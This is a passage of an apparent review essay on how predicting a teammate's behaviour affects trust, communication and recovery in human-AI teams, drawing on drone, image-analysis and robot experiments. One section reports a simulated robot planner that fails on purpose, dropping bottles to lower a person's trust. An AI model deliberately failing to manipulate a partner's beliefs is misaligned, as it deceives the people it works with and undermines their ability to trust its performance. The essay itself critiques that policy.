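# Trust, communication and resilience in human-AI teams: what modelling a teammate's behaviour achieves

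## What it means to model a teammate, and what is claimed for it

A human-AI team, which much of the literature calls a human-autonomy team, consists of at least one person and at least one AI agent with distinct, interdependent roles and a common goal. The members need some way to predict one another's behaviour. Researchers have claimed three benefits for teams that have one: people place the right amount of trust in the machine, communication takes less effort and goes wrong less often, and the team copes better with unexpected events. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review that deals mainly with military teams, judges that a human-AI team will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can understand and predict what the AI system does, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input and control it in time.

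A reconnaissance drone can have a crew of three, an arrangement that researchers have also used in laboratory experiments. The navigator and photographer are people, and the pilot is an AI agent. The navigator plans the route and knows the altitude and speed limits around each target. The photographer operates the camera and needs the aircraft at a suitable altitude and speed. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed.

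The photographer has to predict whether the pilot will hold its height until she has a good picture or start climbing as soon as the aircraft has crossed the target. The navigator has to predict how early the pilot needs a waypoint to make the turn, and whether it will circle, fly straight on or head home if none arrives. The two people also have to predict each other's behaviour. A navigator who knows that this photographer usually wants a second pass will hold back the next waypoint. The pilot's software has to predict what its teammates will do too. If the photographer has sent nothing for twenty seconds, the right manoeuvre depends on whether she has her picture and forgot to report it or is still struggling with the focus.

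### Partner models, shared models and theory of mind

A partner model is whatever a team member uses to predict a teammate's actions, abilities or errors. The photographer's model may be just a rule of thumb, such as "the pilot turns a few seconds after I confirm the picture". The pilot's model may be a statistical model that engineers fitted to logs of earlier flights, or a fixed assumption, written in a single line of code, that every photographer needs fifteen seconds.

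The crew has mutual models when the person has a partner model of the AI and the AI has one of the person. The two models may differ, and either may be wrong. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, use a framework by Wang and Goel to describe how they usually differ: people attribute to AI systems mental states the systems do not have, while the systems build statistical predictions of human behaviour.

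A shared mental model is an overlapping understanding of the task, the roles and the plan. All three crew members may know the order of the targets, the limits at each one and who decides when to give one up, yet the photographer may not know how the pilot handles a gust of wind. The literature separates shared mental models from partner models less clearly. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) lists four subjects that a shared mental model can cover: the equipment, the task, the teammates' skills and weaknesses, and the interactions that the work requires. Knowledge of a teammate's weaknesses is a partner model, so a reported benefit of "shared mental models" may come from modelling the partner or from a shared understanding of the task, roles and plan.

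Theory of mind means predicting others by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to them. A photographer can use a rule of thumb to predict that the pilot will climb after a pass, but if she reasons that it is climbing because it has registered her picture as complete, she also knows which message would bring it back down. Applied to machines, the term refers only to this function and does not imply that the machine has experiences. Yin and colleagues argue that researchers who test an AI system's theory of mind are in fact observing behaviour prediction. They also cite a 2024 test by Gu and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered about 90 per cent of theory-of-mind questions correctly but only about half of the questions that asked it to predict behaviour. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores do not show what current models can do. The gap still matters because a teammate needs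 to predict behaviour, and GPT-4 often failed to do so despite scoring well on beliefs.

### Reliability, reliance and robustness

Reliability is how often an agent performs its task correctly. Predictability is how well a teammate can foresee the agent's behaviour, including its errors. Suppose Program A holds the right altitude on 95 of 100 passes and its five failures come at random. Program B holds it on only 85, but all fifteen failures come in strong crosswinds, and the photographer knows this. Program A is more reliable, but Program B is more predictable. With Program B, the crew can postpone the windy passes and leave the rest unchecked. With Program A, the photographer has to check the altitude every time, since any pass might fail.

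Researchers have not always distinguished predictability from reliability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an often-cited review, groups reliability, predictability and ability under "performance". For one source, the review's text gives predictability as the first stage of trust between people, but its summary table lists reliability instead.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act or accepting its output. They separate the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A photographer may trust the AI pilot completely but still check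 the altimeter because regulations require it, or distrust the pilot but let it fly because her hands are full. Trust and reliance can also diverge in experiments. In one that Lyons and colleagues cite, compliance doubled when participants saw why a path planner recommended re-routing an uncrewed aircraft, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared.

People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call this kind of failure misuse. They call the opposite failure disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Calibrated trust matches what the agent can do in the case at hand. Lee and See add two measures, resolution and specificity.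 Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A photographer whose trust rating rises only from six to seven while the pilot's success rate rises from 50 to 95 per cent has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment.

Predictability should make trust more specific. A photographer who knows only that Program B succeeds on 85 per cent of passes can have the right amount of trust on average but the wrong amount on every pass, too much in a crosswind and too little in calm air. If she can foresee the errors, she can adjust her trust for each pass.

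The last pair of terms, robustness and resilience, concerns disturbances. Robustness means maintaining performance through a disturbance, as when the pilot corrects for a gust and the picture is still sharp. Resilience means responding, adapting and recovering when events go beyond what the team had prepared for. For example, the link between navigator and pilot might fail in mid-flight. The crew has no procedure for this, so it starts passing waypoints through the photographer, and performance dips and then recovers. If an experimenter cuts the link on purpose to see what the crew will do, the failure is called a perturbation.

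### Where the claims come from

The most general case for predictability comes from a five-page essay by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They start from joint activity among people, an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate with one another, and identify four requirements. The parties must enter a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and signal before dropping out. They must be mutually predictable. They must also be mutually directable, so that each can change what the other does when priorities shift. Finally, they must maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions on which their messages depend.

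The argument for predictability is that people in highly interdependent work can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what the others will do. Skilled teams make these predictions using shared knowledge and their own habits of coordination, which develop over long experience together. Organisations with high turnover lack that experience and use explicit procedures instead. A drone crew whose pilot software changed every month would lack it in much the same way.

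Klein and colleagues also describe the extra work people do when they know too little about a teammate. At an army exercise they watched a critical event appear on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to make sure. Signals, monitoring and acknowledgements all take time and energy, and partners in a joint activity owe it to each other to keep this effort low.

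They observe that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. As one teammate's model of its partner improves, the partner's model can therefore become less accurate. For example, if the AI pilot learns the photographer's habits and times its turns to suit her, her model of the pilot goes out of date, and she may become reluctant to adapt in return.

The other example comes from aviation. Automation can compensate for the uneven lift caused by ice on a wing, but the crew can't see it doing so and may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared. In the terms above, the machine's robustness has undermined the team's resilience. Klein and colleagues think the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, is a poor one because such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

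These arguments rest on observed cases, and the essay contains no experiment. Its judgement that no automation existing or in prospect at the time could fully enter a Basic Compact dates from 2004, long before agents could converse in ordinary language.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, tried to turn these ideas into something an engineer could build. Their central concept is interdependence, the set of complementary relationships through which parties manage dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, such as the photographer's need for a pilot because she cannot fly the aircraft. Others are soft, such as the navigator's remark that cloud is moving in, which nobody strictly requires but may save a pass. They report that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

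They derive three requirements from interdependence. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible to others, and being able to read theirs. Predictability means acting foreseeably enough that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own, and taking their actions into account in turn. Directability means being able to direct others' behaviour and to accept direction from them. Each requirement applies to both person and machine, and the designer aims for enough of each to support the relationships between them. For example, the photographer needs to see whether the pilot is holding altitude, but a running report of engine temperature would only distract her.

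Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest with 26 teams from eight countries. The contest compared whole systems, so its results cannot show how much predictability contributed.

Bonnie Muir's 1994 account of trust in machines also starts from predictability. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes it as a grid. One side lists the expectations that the sociologist Bernard Barber found in trust, which Lee and See give as competence, persistence and fiduciary responsibility. The other lists the stages that the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna identified in the development of trust between partners. In the first stage, predictability, the photographer expects the pilot to do what she has seen it do. In the second, dependability, she judges how consistent the pilot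 is in general. In the last, faith, her trust extends to situations she has never seen.

Tests have not supported the idea that trust grows from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, expected this order when they had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later re-examination, their results pointed the opposite way. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure and did not find that faith best predicted overall trust. In Jieun Lee's thesis, whose first replication had twelve participants, dependability predicted trust best throughout. Predictability did not rank first in any of these results. However, they do not refute the broader claim, because the analyses relate people's ratings of a machine's predictability to their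 ratings of trust. They do not test whether people who can actually foresee a machine's errors trust it more appropriately.

*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) surveys 134 articles on systems in which people work with agents that learn from reward. It discusses the three benefits in order, starting with communication, then trust between the communicating parties, then resilience, which Li treats as depending on both. Li uses this order to arrange design problems and offers no data that test it. Li takes the definition of resilience from Zieba and colleagues, as the ability to anticipate and avoid accidents and to recover from them to a normal state, but adds that resilience makes a system more robust, which blurs the distinction between resilience and robustness.

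### Tool or teammate

Some researchers object to the word "teammate". Ben Shneiderman, whom the National Academies quote, asks whether designers can deliver on the image or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", names that make clear that the system serves people's goals and people stay in control. The committee cites Groom and Nass for similar points, along with a 2005 paper by Klein, Feltovich and Woods, three of the five people who had set out the ten challenges a year earlier.

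In the drone example, a photographer who is told that the piloting software is her teammate may expect it to notice that she is struggling and offer another pass, as a human pilot might. If the software has no such function, the label has given her a false partner model. Klein and colleagues had already warned that people often predict what teammates will do by consulting their own way of thinking, and that this usually fails with machines.

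The committee granted that these arguments have merit but kept the word on functional grounds. It defined a team as a group whose members depend on one another to carry out a common goal. A soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates because they have neither interdependent capabilities nor a shared understanding of the task. People who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. Search dogs can be team members. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, they worked in interdependent roles with rescuers and drones, and nobody required them to search the way a person would. The committee also rejected the idea that team membership implies equal agency, responsibility or authority.

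The term thus requires interdependence, not personhood, and the AI pilot qualifies because it needs the navigator's waypoints and the photographer's confirmations, and they need it to fly. The same software might be just a tool in another setting. Lyons and colleagues contrast an autopilot, on which a pilot sets heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift, with an autonomous drone that replaces a trusted wingman. The human pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to cede control to the drone and believe that it will help.

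This reply settles how to use the word "teammate", but not Shneiderman's other question, whether people who hear "teammate" form less accurate expectations than people who hear "tool". Lyons and colleagues believe that close cooperation with a machine draws on social habits that evolved among humans. If they are right, the risk of false expectations grows with the same kind of interdependence that qualifies a machine as a teammate.

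### The claims as a chain

Taken together, these writings make four claims that experiments can test separately:

- (a) A partner model allows a team member to predict its partner.
- (b) Prediction produces fitting trust.
- (c) Prediction reduces communication and improves it.
- (d) Mutual models help the team through unexpected events.

A person can have a detailed model of an AI agent, and be confident in it, yet be unable to predict what the agent will do. The claim that models allow prediction therefore needs testing, and an experimenter can test it by asking the photographer, before each pass, what the pilot is about to do.

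Trust is best judged by whether it rises and falls with what the agent can do from one case to the next. A higher average rating would not show this, since people might trust a machine more because its behaviour looks regular, even if it is regularly wrong. Predicting a machine's behaviour can also guide trust only while the predictions are imperfect. On Lee and See's definition, trust applies only where some uncertainty remains, and Lyons and colleagues suggest that people may not need to relate socially to a machine whose actions they can predict precisely.

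Communication is harder to score. Lyons and colleagues report that, in research on human teams, high performers ask fewer questions and effective members send information before anyone requests it. Teammates who predict each other better could therefore ask fewer questions but send more unprompted messages, and the total might not change. A team may also be quiet because its members know each other well or because they have lost common ground without noticing. Message counts mean little unless the experimenter also records whether the right information arrived in time.

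The claim about unexpected events is the most ambitious, but people and machines build partner models mostly from routine operation, which is a poor guide to such events. Learning when the pilot turns does not teach a photographer what it does when the navigator's link fails. To support the claim as stated, an experiment would also have to compare teams that have mutual models with teams in which only one side models the other.

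Li places communication before trust, whereas in the chain both depend directly on prediction. Experiments could decide between these two accounts. If the chain is right, a photographer who learned to predict the pilot's errors just by watching it fly should trust it more appropriately, even if the crew exchanged no additional messages.

An experimenter cannot tell from a better team result, such as more targets photographed, which of the four claims is true, or whether any of them is. A pilot program that flies better would raise the number of photographs, the trust ratings and the recovery rate even if no one had predicted anything. To attribute such gains to the partner model, the experimenter has to hold the agent's reliability constant and vary only how well its teammates can predict what it does.

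## Theory: how a model of a partner could produce trust and recovery

On paper, we can easily hold an agent's reliability constant and vary only how well its partner can predict what the agent will do. Suppose the drone crew sends its photographs to an analyst, who works with an AI agent that marks each picture as showing a vehicle or not. The agent is right on 80 per cent of pictures. The analyst is right on 90 per cent of the pictures she studies herself, but each one takes her 60 seconds. Accepting the agent's answer takes 5 seconds.

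If the 20 errors all fall in a type of picture she can recognise, such as those taken at dusk, she accepts the agent's answers for the other 80 and studies the dusk pictures herself. Those 80 answers are all correct and she gets 18 of the 20 right, so the team scores 98 per cent in 1,600 seconds. If the errors fall at random, she can only accept everything, study everything or study an arbitrary sample.

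| What the analyst does | Correct out of 100 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 500 |
| Studies every picture | 90 | 6,000 |
| Studies 20 pictures at random, accepts the rest | 82 | 1,600 |
| Studies the 20 dusk pictures, accepts the rest | 98 | 1,600 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. The analyst also does the same amount of work in the last two rows, and the 16 additional correct answers come entirely from her partner model.

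The example generously assumes that she recognises dusk at a glance, that the agent never errs in daylight and that dusk pictures are no harder for her than others. If she were right on only half of the dusk pictures, the team would score 90 per cent, no better than she does alone, though it would finish in about a quarter of the time.

Whether she should accept an answer also depends on what a mistake costs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked this out for a person who can either accept a recommendation or solve the case herself. Say that a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and solving a case costs e points of effort. Let p be the probability that the agent is right on the case at hand, and q the person's own accuracy. Accepting is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, and solving is worth q − c(1 − q) − e.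 She should accept whenever

p ≥ q − e/(1 + c)

If q = 0.9 and e = 0.5, the threshold is 0.65 when a mistake loses 1 point and 0.85 when it loses 9. When errors fall at random, p is 0.8 for every picture, so the analyst should accept everything under the 1-point penalty and study everything under the 9-point penalty. When errors fall only at dusk, p is 0 for the dusk pictures and 1 for the rest, so under either penalty she should study the dusk pictures and accept the rest. With her partner model, the team then scores an extra 0.26 points per picture under the 1-point penalty and an extra 1.2 under the 9-point penalty.

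Bansal and colleagues argue from this rule that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. To apply this idea, they trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score instead of their own accuracy. They used two types of classifier on each of four real datasets, which covered credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected score rose in six of the eight combinations, but it depends on the classifier's own stated confidence. When they scored decisions by whether they were actually right or wrong, the score fell in all eight. The tests also used a simulated person who took the stated confidence at face value. The results do not refute the argument for predictability, but this way of training for it did not deliver the benefit.

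### From experience to selective trust

In practice nobody gives the analyst a value for p. She has to estimate it from what she has seen the agent do, and Bayesian updating gives a standard way to combine new evidence with an initial expectation. It describes her expectation with a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible reliabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape and work like counts of earlier successes and failures. After she has seen s successes and f failures, her expected reliability is

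(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose she starts with Beta(2, 2), as if she had already seen two successes and two failures, so her initial estimate is 0.5. She then checks 20 answers and finds that 16 are right. Her estimate rises to 18/24, or 0.75.

Suppose that all 16 successes were daylight pictures (type A) and all 4 failures were dusk pictures (type B). If she keeps a separate estimate for each type, starting from the same Beta(2, 2), the same 20 pictures give 18/20, or 0.90, for daylight and 2/8, or 0.25, for dusk. The single estimate of 0.75 was too low for daylight and much too high for dusk, even though it is almost the same as the average of the separate estimates over the 20 pictures, 0.77.

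Prediction therefore makes trust more selective but does not always raise it. It can also either reduce or increase reliance, depending on the threshold. With the threshold of 0.65, an analyst with one overall estimate accepts everything, and separate estimates lead her to accept less. With the threshold of 0.85, one overall estimate leads her to study everything, and separate estimates lead her to accept more. Average trust and average reliance are therefore both poor measures of the benefit.

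Selective trust makes each estimate less certain, because it rests on fewer observations. The estimate for dusk pictures comes from only four cases, and its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the overall estimate. The analyst also has to pick the right categories. If she sorted the pictures by which of two cameras took them, and there were 8 successes and 2 failures for each camera, both estimates would be 0.71 and she could predict errors no better than before.

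People also weigh evidence less evenly than the formula does. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, kept the Beta distribution but let a success and a failure add different amounts, which they fitted to each person. They used records of 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while using an imperfect detector to help check the drones' pictures for threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, they used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models simplified to use the same information.

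For most people, failures counted for more than successes. If an agent's reliability stays at r, and each success has weight w and each failure has weight v, trust in this model settles at rw / (rw + (1 − r)v). In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w to 20 and v to 50. Trust in an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would then settle at 0.62. A trust rating is not strictly a probability, so it need not equal the agent's reliability, but the formula shows that trust can become stable without becoming calibrated.

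Some participants did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and another "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the detector did. A machine that estimated trust only from its own record of successes would misjudge both groups. The model also assumes that the detector's ability never changes. It uses one trust value for the whole detector, so it does not show whether people trust selectively.

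The same simplification appears when people tell one another how much they trust an agent. *TIP* (2023) extends Beta updating to teams in which a person also learns from a human teammate's trust in the robot. It assumes that people report their trust truthfully and as a single number. An analyst who told a colleague "0.75" would pass on her overall estimate but nothing she knew about dusk. Telling him not to accept the agent's answers at dusk would help him much more.

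### A robot that plans around trust

The machine can also have a model of its partner, which might predict whether the person will let it act. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that does this, extending their earlier work on planning with trust. In their task, a person and a robot arm clear a table that holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. If the robot succeeds, the team earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses no points if the robot drops a bottle, 4 if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. The team earns no points when the person steps in.

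The planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. In a partially observable process, some of the state is hidden, so the planner assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part, revises these probabilities after each observation, and uses them to choose its actions. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief.

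In the trust-POMDP, the visible part of the state is which objects remain on the table, and the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust summarises the history of the interaction, which would otherwise grow too long for the planner to handle. The planner also needs two smaller models. The trust dynamics give the probability of each new trust level after the robot succeeds or fails, or after the person steps in. The human policy gives the probability that the person steps in, given her trust and the object. Chen and colleagues fitted both models to data from 222 online participants, who rated their trust after every move with Bonnie Muir's questionnaire.

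In the human policy, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed. The model weights the gain from success and the loss from failure by their probabilities and adds them to get the expected gain, x. An S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), then converts x into the probability that the person lets the robot continue. Someone who gives the robot an even chance with the wine glass expects to lose 3 points, and in the model she has a 5 per cent probability of letting it continue. If she thinks it will succeed nine times in ten, she expects to gain 1.8 points, and the probability rises to 86 per cent. For a bottle, an even chance of success is enough for a probability of 62 per cent. The robot can therefore demonstrate its skill on the bottles to someone who would still stop it from touching the glass.

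The planner found this strategy by maximising the total reward for the whole task, starting with the bottles and leaving the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The robot never failed in either condition. Teams with the trust-POMDP earned significantly more points in both an online experiment with 201 people and a real-robot experiment with 20. Online, participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71 per cent.

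Average trust did not differ significantly between the conditions. The gain came from the robot reaching for the glass when people were ready for it. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed rule of starting with the easy objects, which would have produced much the same order, so the experiment doesn't show how much the trust estimate contributed. Their model of human choices fitted the data only slightly better with trust than without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though the version with trust had more free parameters.

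The planner can also try to lower trust. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times out of ten. They cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. Under the resulting policy, the robot started with the can to test the simulated person's trust. If she did not step in, the planner inferred that her trust was high and had the robot drop the bottles deliberately, so that she would be more likely to rescue the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy lost 1.36 points on average, while a policy that maximised trust lost 1.65.

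However, the deliberate failures would teach a real person something false. The robot handles bottles well, but the planner has to make her doubt this because it represents trust as one number. A warning that the robot often drops glasses would correct only her mistaken belief. Chen and colleagues note that human teammates can use language to set expectations, which their robot arm could not, and that modelling trust with several dimensions might be more accurate. Their simulation also leaves out the risk that someone discovers the robot failed on purpose, which would give them reason to doubt what any later failure meant.

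Other planners use more detailed partner models. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the person is a supervisor who can take over, and her trust depends on the incidents the robot encounters and how it handles them. The planner in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) comes closer to mutual models than a single trust level does, because it calibrates what the person and robot believe about each other's intentions and capabilities. The paper reports that this increased both team performance and trust.

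### Two people in a corridor

Partners who model each other can also fail to coordinate because of it. Suppose two people are walking towards each other down a corridor. Each predicts that the other will keep going straight, so each steps aside, and both step towards the same wall. Each then predicts that the other will stay on that side, so both step back. Each prediction was reasonable at the time, but it failed because the other person was also acting on a prediction.

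More thinking does not necessarily help. If two people each expect the other to step back, both stay where they are and still collide. They will keep making matching moves as long as they reason in the same way from the same position. To avoid this, they need a convention or a signal, or one of them has to think a step further than the other. Researchers have therefore tested whether an agent's depth of reasoning should match its partner's.

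*A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates this encounter on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Each simulated pedestrian has a plan for its own path and a set of probabilities for where the other will walk. If these together imply too high a risk of getting too close, the pedestrian changes its plan. In 100 runs where two identical pedestrians met head-on without any expectation about which side to pass on, they got into the sidestepping dance 6 times and collided twice. In another 100 runs, each started 10 centimetres off centre, on different sides, and neither problem occurred.

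He then gave the pedestrians a bias about which side the other would take. There were 3 dances and no collisions when both had the same bias, as people might in a country with a common custom, compared with 26 dances and 25 collisions when their biases were opposed. The predictions were equally strong in both versions, so the difference came only from whether they were compatible.

Siebinga thinks the collision count is high because his pedestrians can communicate only by moving, whereas real people would gesture or speak. He also cites an experiment by Nummenmaa and colleagues in which people looked at, and walked to, the side opposite an animated pedestrian's gaze, so a glance can be enough to settle which side each person takes. Siebinga has not validated the model against real encounters, partly because researchers have hardly ever recorded the dance. One researcher said in an interview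 that he had tried to reproduce it in a laboratory and failed.

A robot and a person who meet in a hallway can avoid repeatedly stepping into each other's way if the robot commits to one side early. According to *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), Pacchierotti and colleagues proposed that the robot should move to the customary side in good time and clearly yield. They found that people felt crowded if it passed too close, while a very wide detour looked inefficient.

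Stopping is not a safe alternative. *Walking with Robots* (2026), an analysis of video from transit spaces, describes a cleaning robot that stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. If it had kept moving, it would probably have been out of their way before they reached it. Instead, they had to stop too, unsure whether to wait or go round.

The drone crew could get stuck in a similar way. The pilot's software might hold the aircraft steady because it predicts the photographer needs more time, while she waits for the next pass because she predicts the aircraft is about to climb. Better models of each other's usual behaviour would not settle who should act first, but a short message would, as would a rule that the pilot always climbs after thirty seconds. Prediction can therefore replace some communication, but not all of it.

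### Habits, goals and abilities

A partner model can also fail because the partner changes. Suppose an update improves the analyst's AI agent from 80 correct answers out of 100 to 85, but the 15 remaining errors are now all in daylight pictures. The analyst does not know this and continues to study only the dusk pictures. She accepts the agent's answers on the 80 daylight pictures, of which 65 are right, and gets 18 of the 20 dusk pictures right herself. The team's accuracy falls from 98 per cent to 83, even though the agent's has risen by five percentage points.

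*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. An AI system called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its errors followed a rule that players could discover, such as being wrong about every blue square. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer instead earned nothing. Accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

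Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent halfway through 150 rounds. Teams did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved, because players had to learn a new rule.

Ordinary retraining can cause this problem. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then measured what share of the first one's correct answers the second also got right. For a simple classifier that predicted deaths in hospital, the share was only 40 per cent, even though the second classifier was better overall. Penalising new errors during training preserved more of the old correct answers, at first with little loss of performance.

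The situation may also change while the partner stays the same. A habit model predicts a partner's actions from what the partner has done in similar circumstances. A goal model predicts them from the partner's goals, knowledge and abilities. The two models often make the same predictions in routine work.

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) shows how a habit model and a goal model of the same person can make different predictions. If a shortcut opens for a commuter who always takes the same route home, the habit model predicts the old route and the goal model predicts the shortcut. The researchers asked 264 people to predict such a choice. Of those who had seen the commuter take the old route twice, 94 per cent predicted the shortcut, as did 86 per cent of those who had seen it eight times. People thus rely heavily on goal models, though repetition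 makes them somewhat more willing to predict a habit.

People may rely on habits too much. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after walking a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later. In an experiment by Adams, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the food was then paired with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. A goal model would have predicted the behaviour of only the moderately trained rats.

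Someone who works with a machine therefore needs to know both its purpose and how it chooses its actions. The photographer's rule of thumb about when the pilot turns won't help her once the navigator's link fails and waypoints stop arriving. If she knows that the pilot puts the aircraft's safety first, has fuel for another twenty minutes and accepts waypoints from her console, she can work out that it will probably circle and that she can relay the navigator's instructions. But if the pilot software always flies home after a minute without a waypoint, her prediction will be wrong unless she knows that rule.

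The Beta formula shows the same problem. For a type of case that the analyst has never seen, such as pictures taken through smoke, s and f are both zero, so her estimate stays at the initial 0.5 even if she has seen a hundred thousand daylight pictures. She can do better only if she knows something that connects smoke with her earlier cases, for example that the agent detects vehicles by their outlines and that smoke hides outlines just as dusk does. Knowledge of goals and abilities provides such connections, but tests of machine theory of mind often cover little of either. Yin and colleagues cite a review by Wang and colleagues in which 75.5 per cent of the measures dealt only with beliefs and left out desires, intentions and emotions.

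Even a good model gives the team only a prediction. To recover from the lost link, the photographer also needs a working console, enough time to use it and the authority to direct the pilot. Two crews with identical partner models could recover very differently if only one had a spare channel.

### What a simulation can show

Researchers can combine assumptions like these in a simulation to see what they imply for a whole team over many hours. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) does this. In an agent-based simulation, each team member is a separate piece of software that follows simple rules, and the team's behaviour results from their interactions. Kalluri's simulated people each have a trust level from 0 to 100, which changes as they observe robots succeed, fail and communicate. Kalluri set the rate of trust gain to 1.5 and the rate of loss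 to 2.0, with a further factor of 1.5 to make failures count for more.

In two of Kalluri's simulated scenarios, trust ended higher in the team with the less reliable robots. Each team had five people and five robots working for about 33 simulated hours. When the robots were 90 per cent reliable, the team completed 64 per cent of its tasks successfully and average trust ended at 38.2. When they were 40 per cent reliable, the success rate was 33 per cent and average trust ended at 73.2. Kalluri concludes that trust does not always follow performance, and warns that people may go on trusting unreliable robots despite repeated failures.

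The starting values explain much of this. People began with a trust of 20 in the scenario with reliable robots and 70 in the one with unreliable robots. As expected, trust rose more with the reliable robots, by about 18 points compared with 3, but the run was too short, or the rules not responsive enough, to close the initial gap. In runs where Kalluri varied only reliability, trust was higher with more reliable robots, with a correlation of 0.59.

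The update rules matter just as much. Suppose a robot succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a person's trust starts at 70 per cent, which a Beta(7, 3) distribution can represent. Under the ordinary Bayesian formula, her trust is 43 per cent after 100 tasks. If failures count two and a half times as much as successes, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, trust eventually settles at 21 per cent. In Kalluri's simulation, it rises to 73 per cent. The simulation cannot establish which of these results is closest to how people behave.

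Kalluri compared the simulation with real data from a meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues. For four of eight factors, the simulated correlation with trust fell within the meta-analysis's range, and the ranking of the factors was similar. But he had also used the meta-analysis to set some of the simulation's rules, so this is not an independent test. The preprint is also inconsistent in places. For instance, it gives the unreliable robots' reliability as 40 per cent in the description of the scenario and 30 per cent in the discussion.

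The simulation is more informative about what its assumptions imply. Each failure counted for more than each success, but successes and reassuring messages were frequent enough that total gains in trust exceeded total losses in every scenario. Experimenters could look for this pattern in real people. However, the simulation cannot show whether a partner model makes trust more selective, because each simulated person has a single overall level of trust and cannot learn which tasks a robot will fail.

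## Experiments on predictable agents and human trust

A real person, unlike Kalluri's simulated people, can learn which errors to expect from a machine. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) tested whether this matters by giving people equally accurate agents that made errors in different ways.

Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played a game in which missiles fell towards cities. An agent aimed a crosshair at the missiles, and the player decided when to fire. Each shot exploded in a small circle and destroyed any missile inside it. The player could take over the crosshair at any time to correct the aim. Everyone played three 90-second rounds with each agent, and the missiles came faster in each round.

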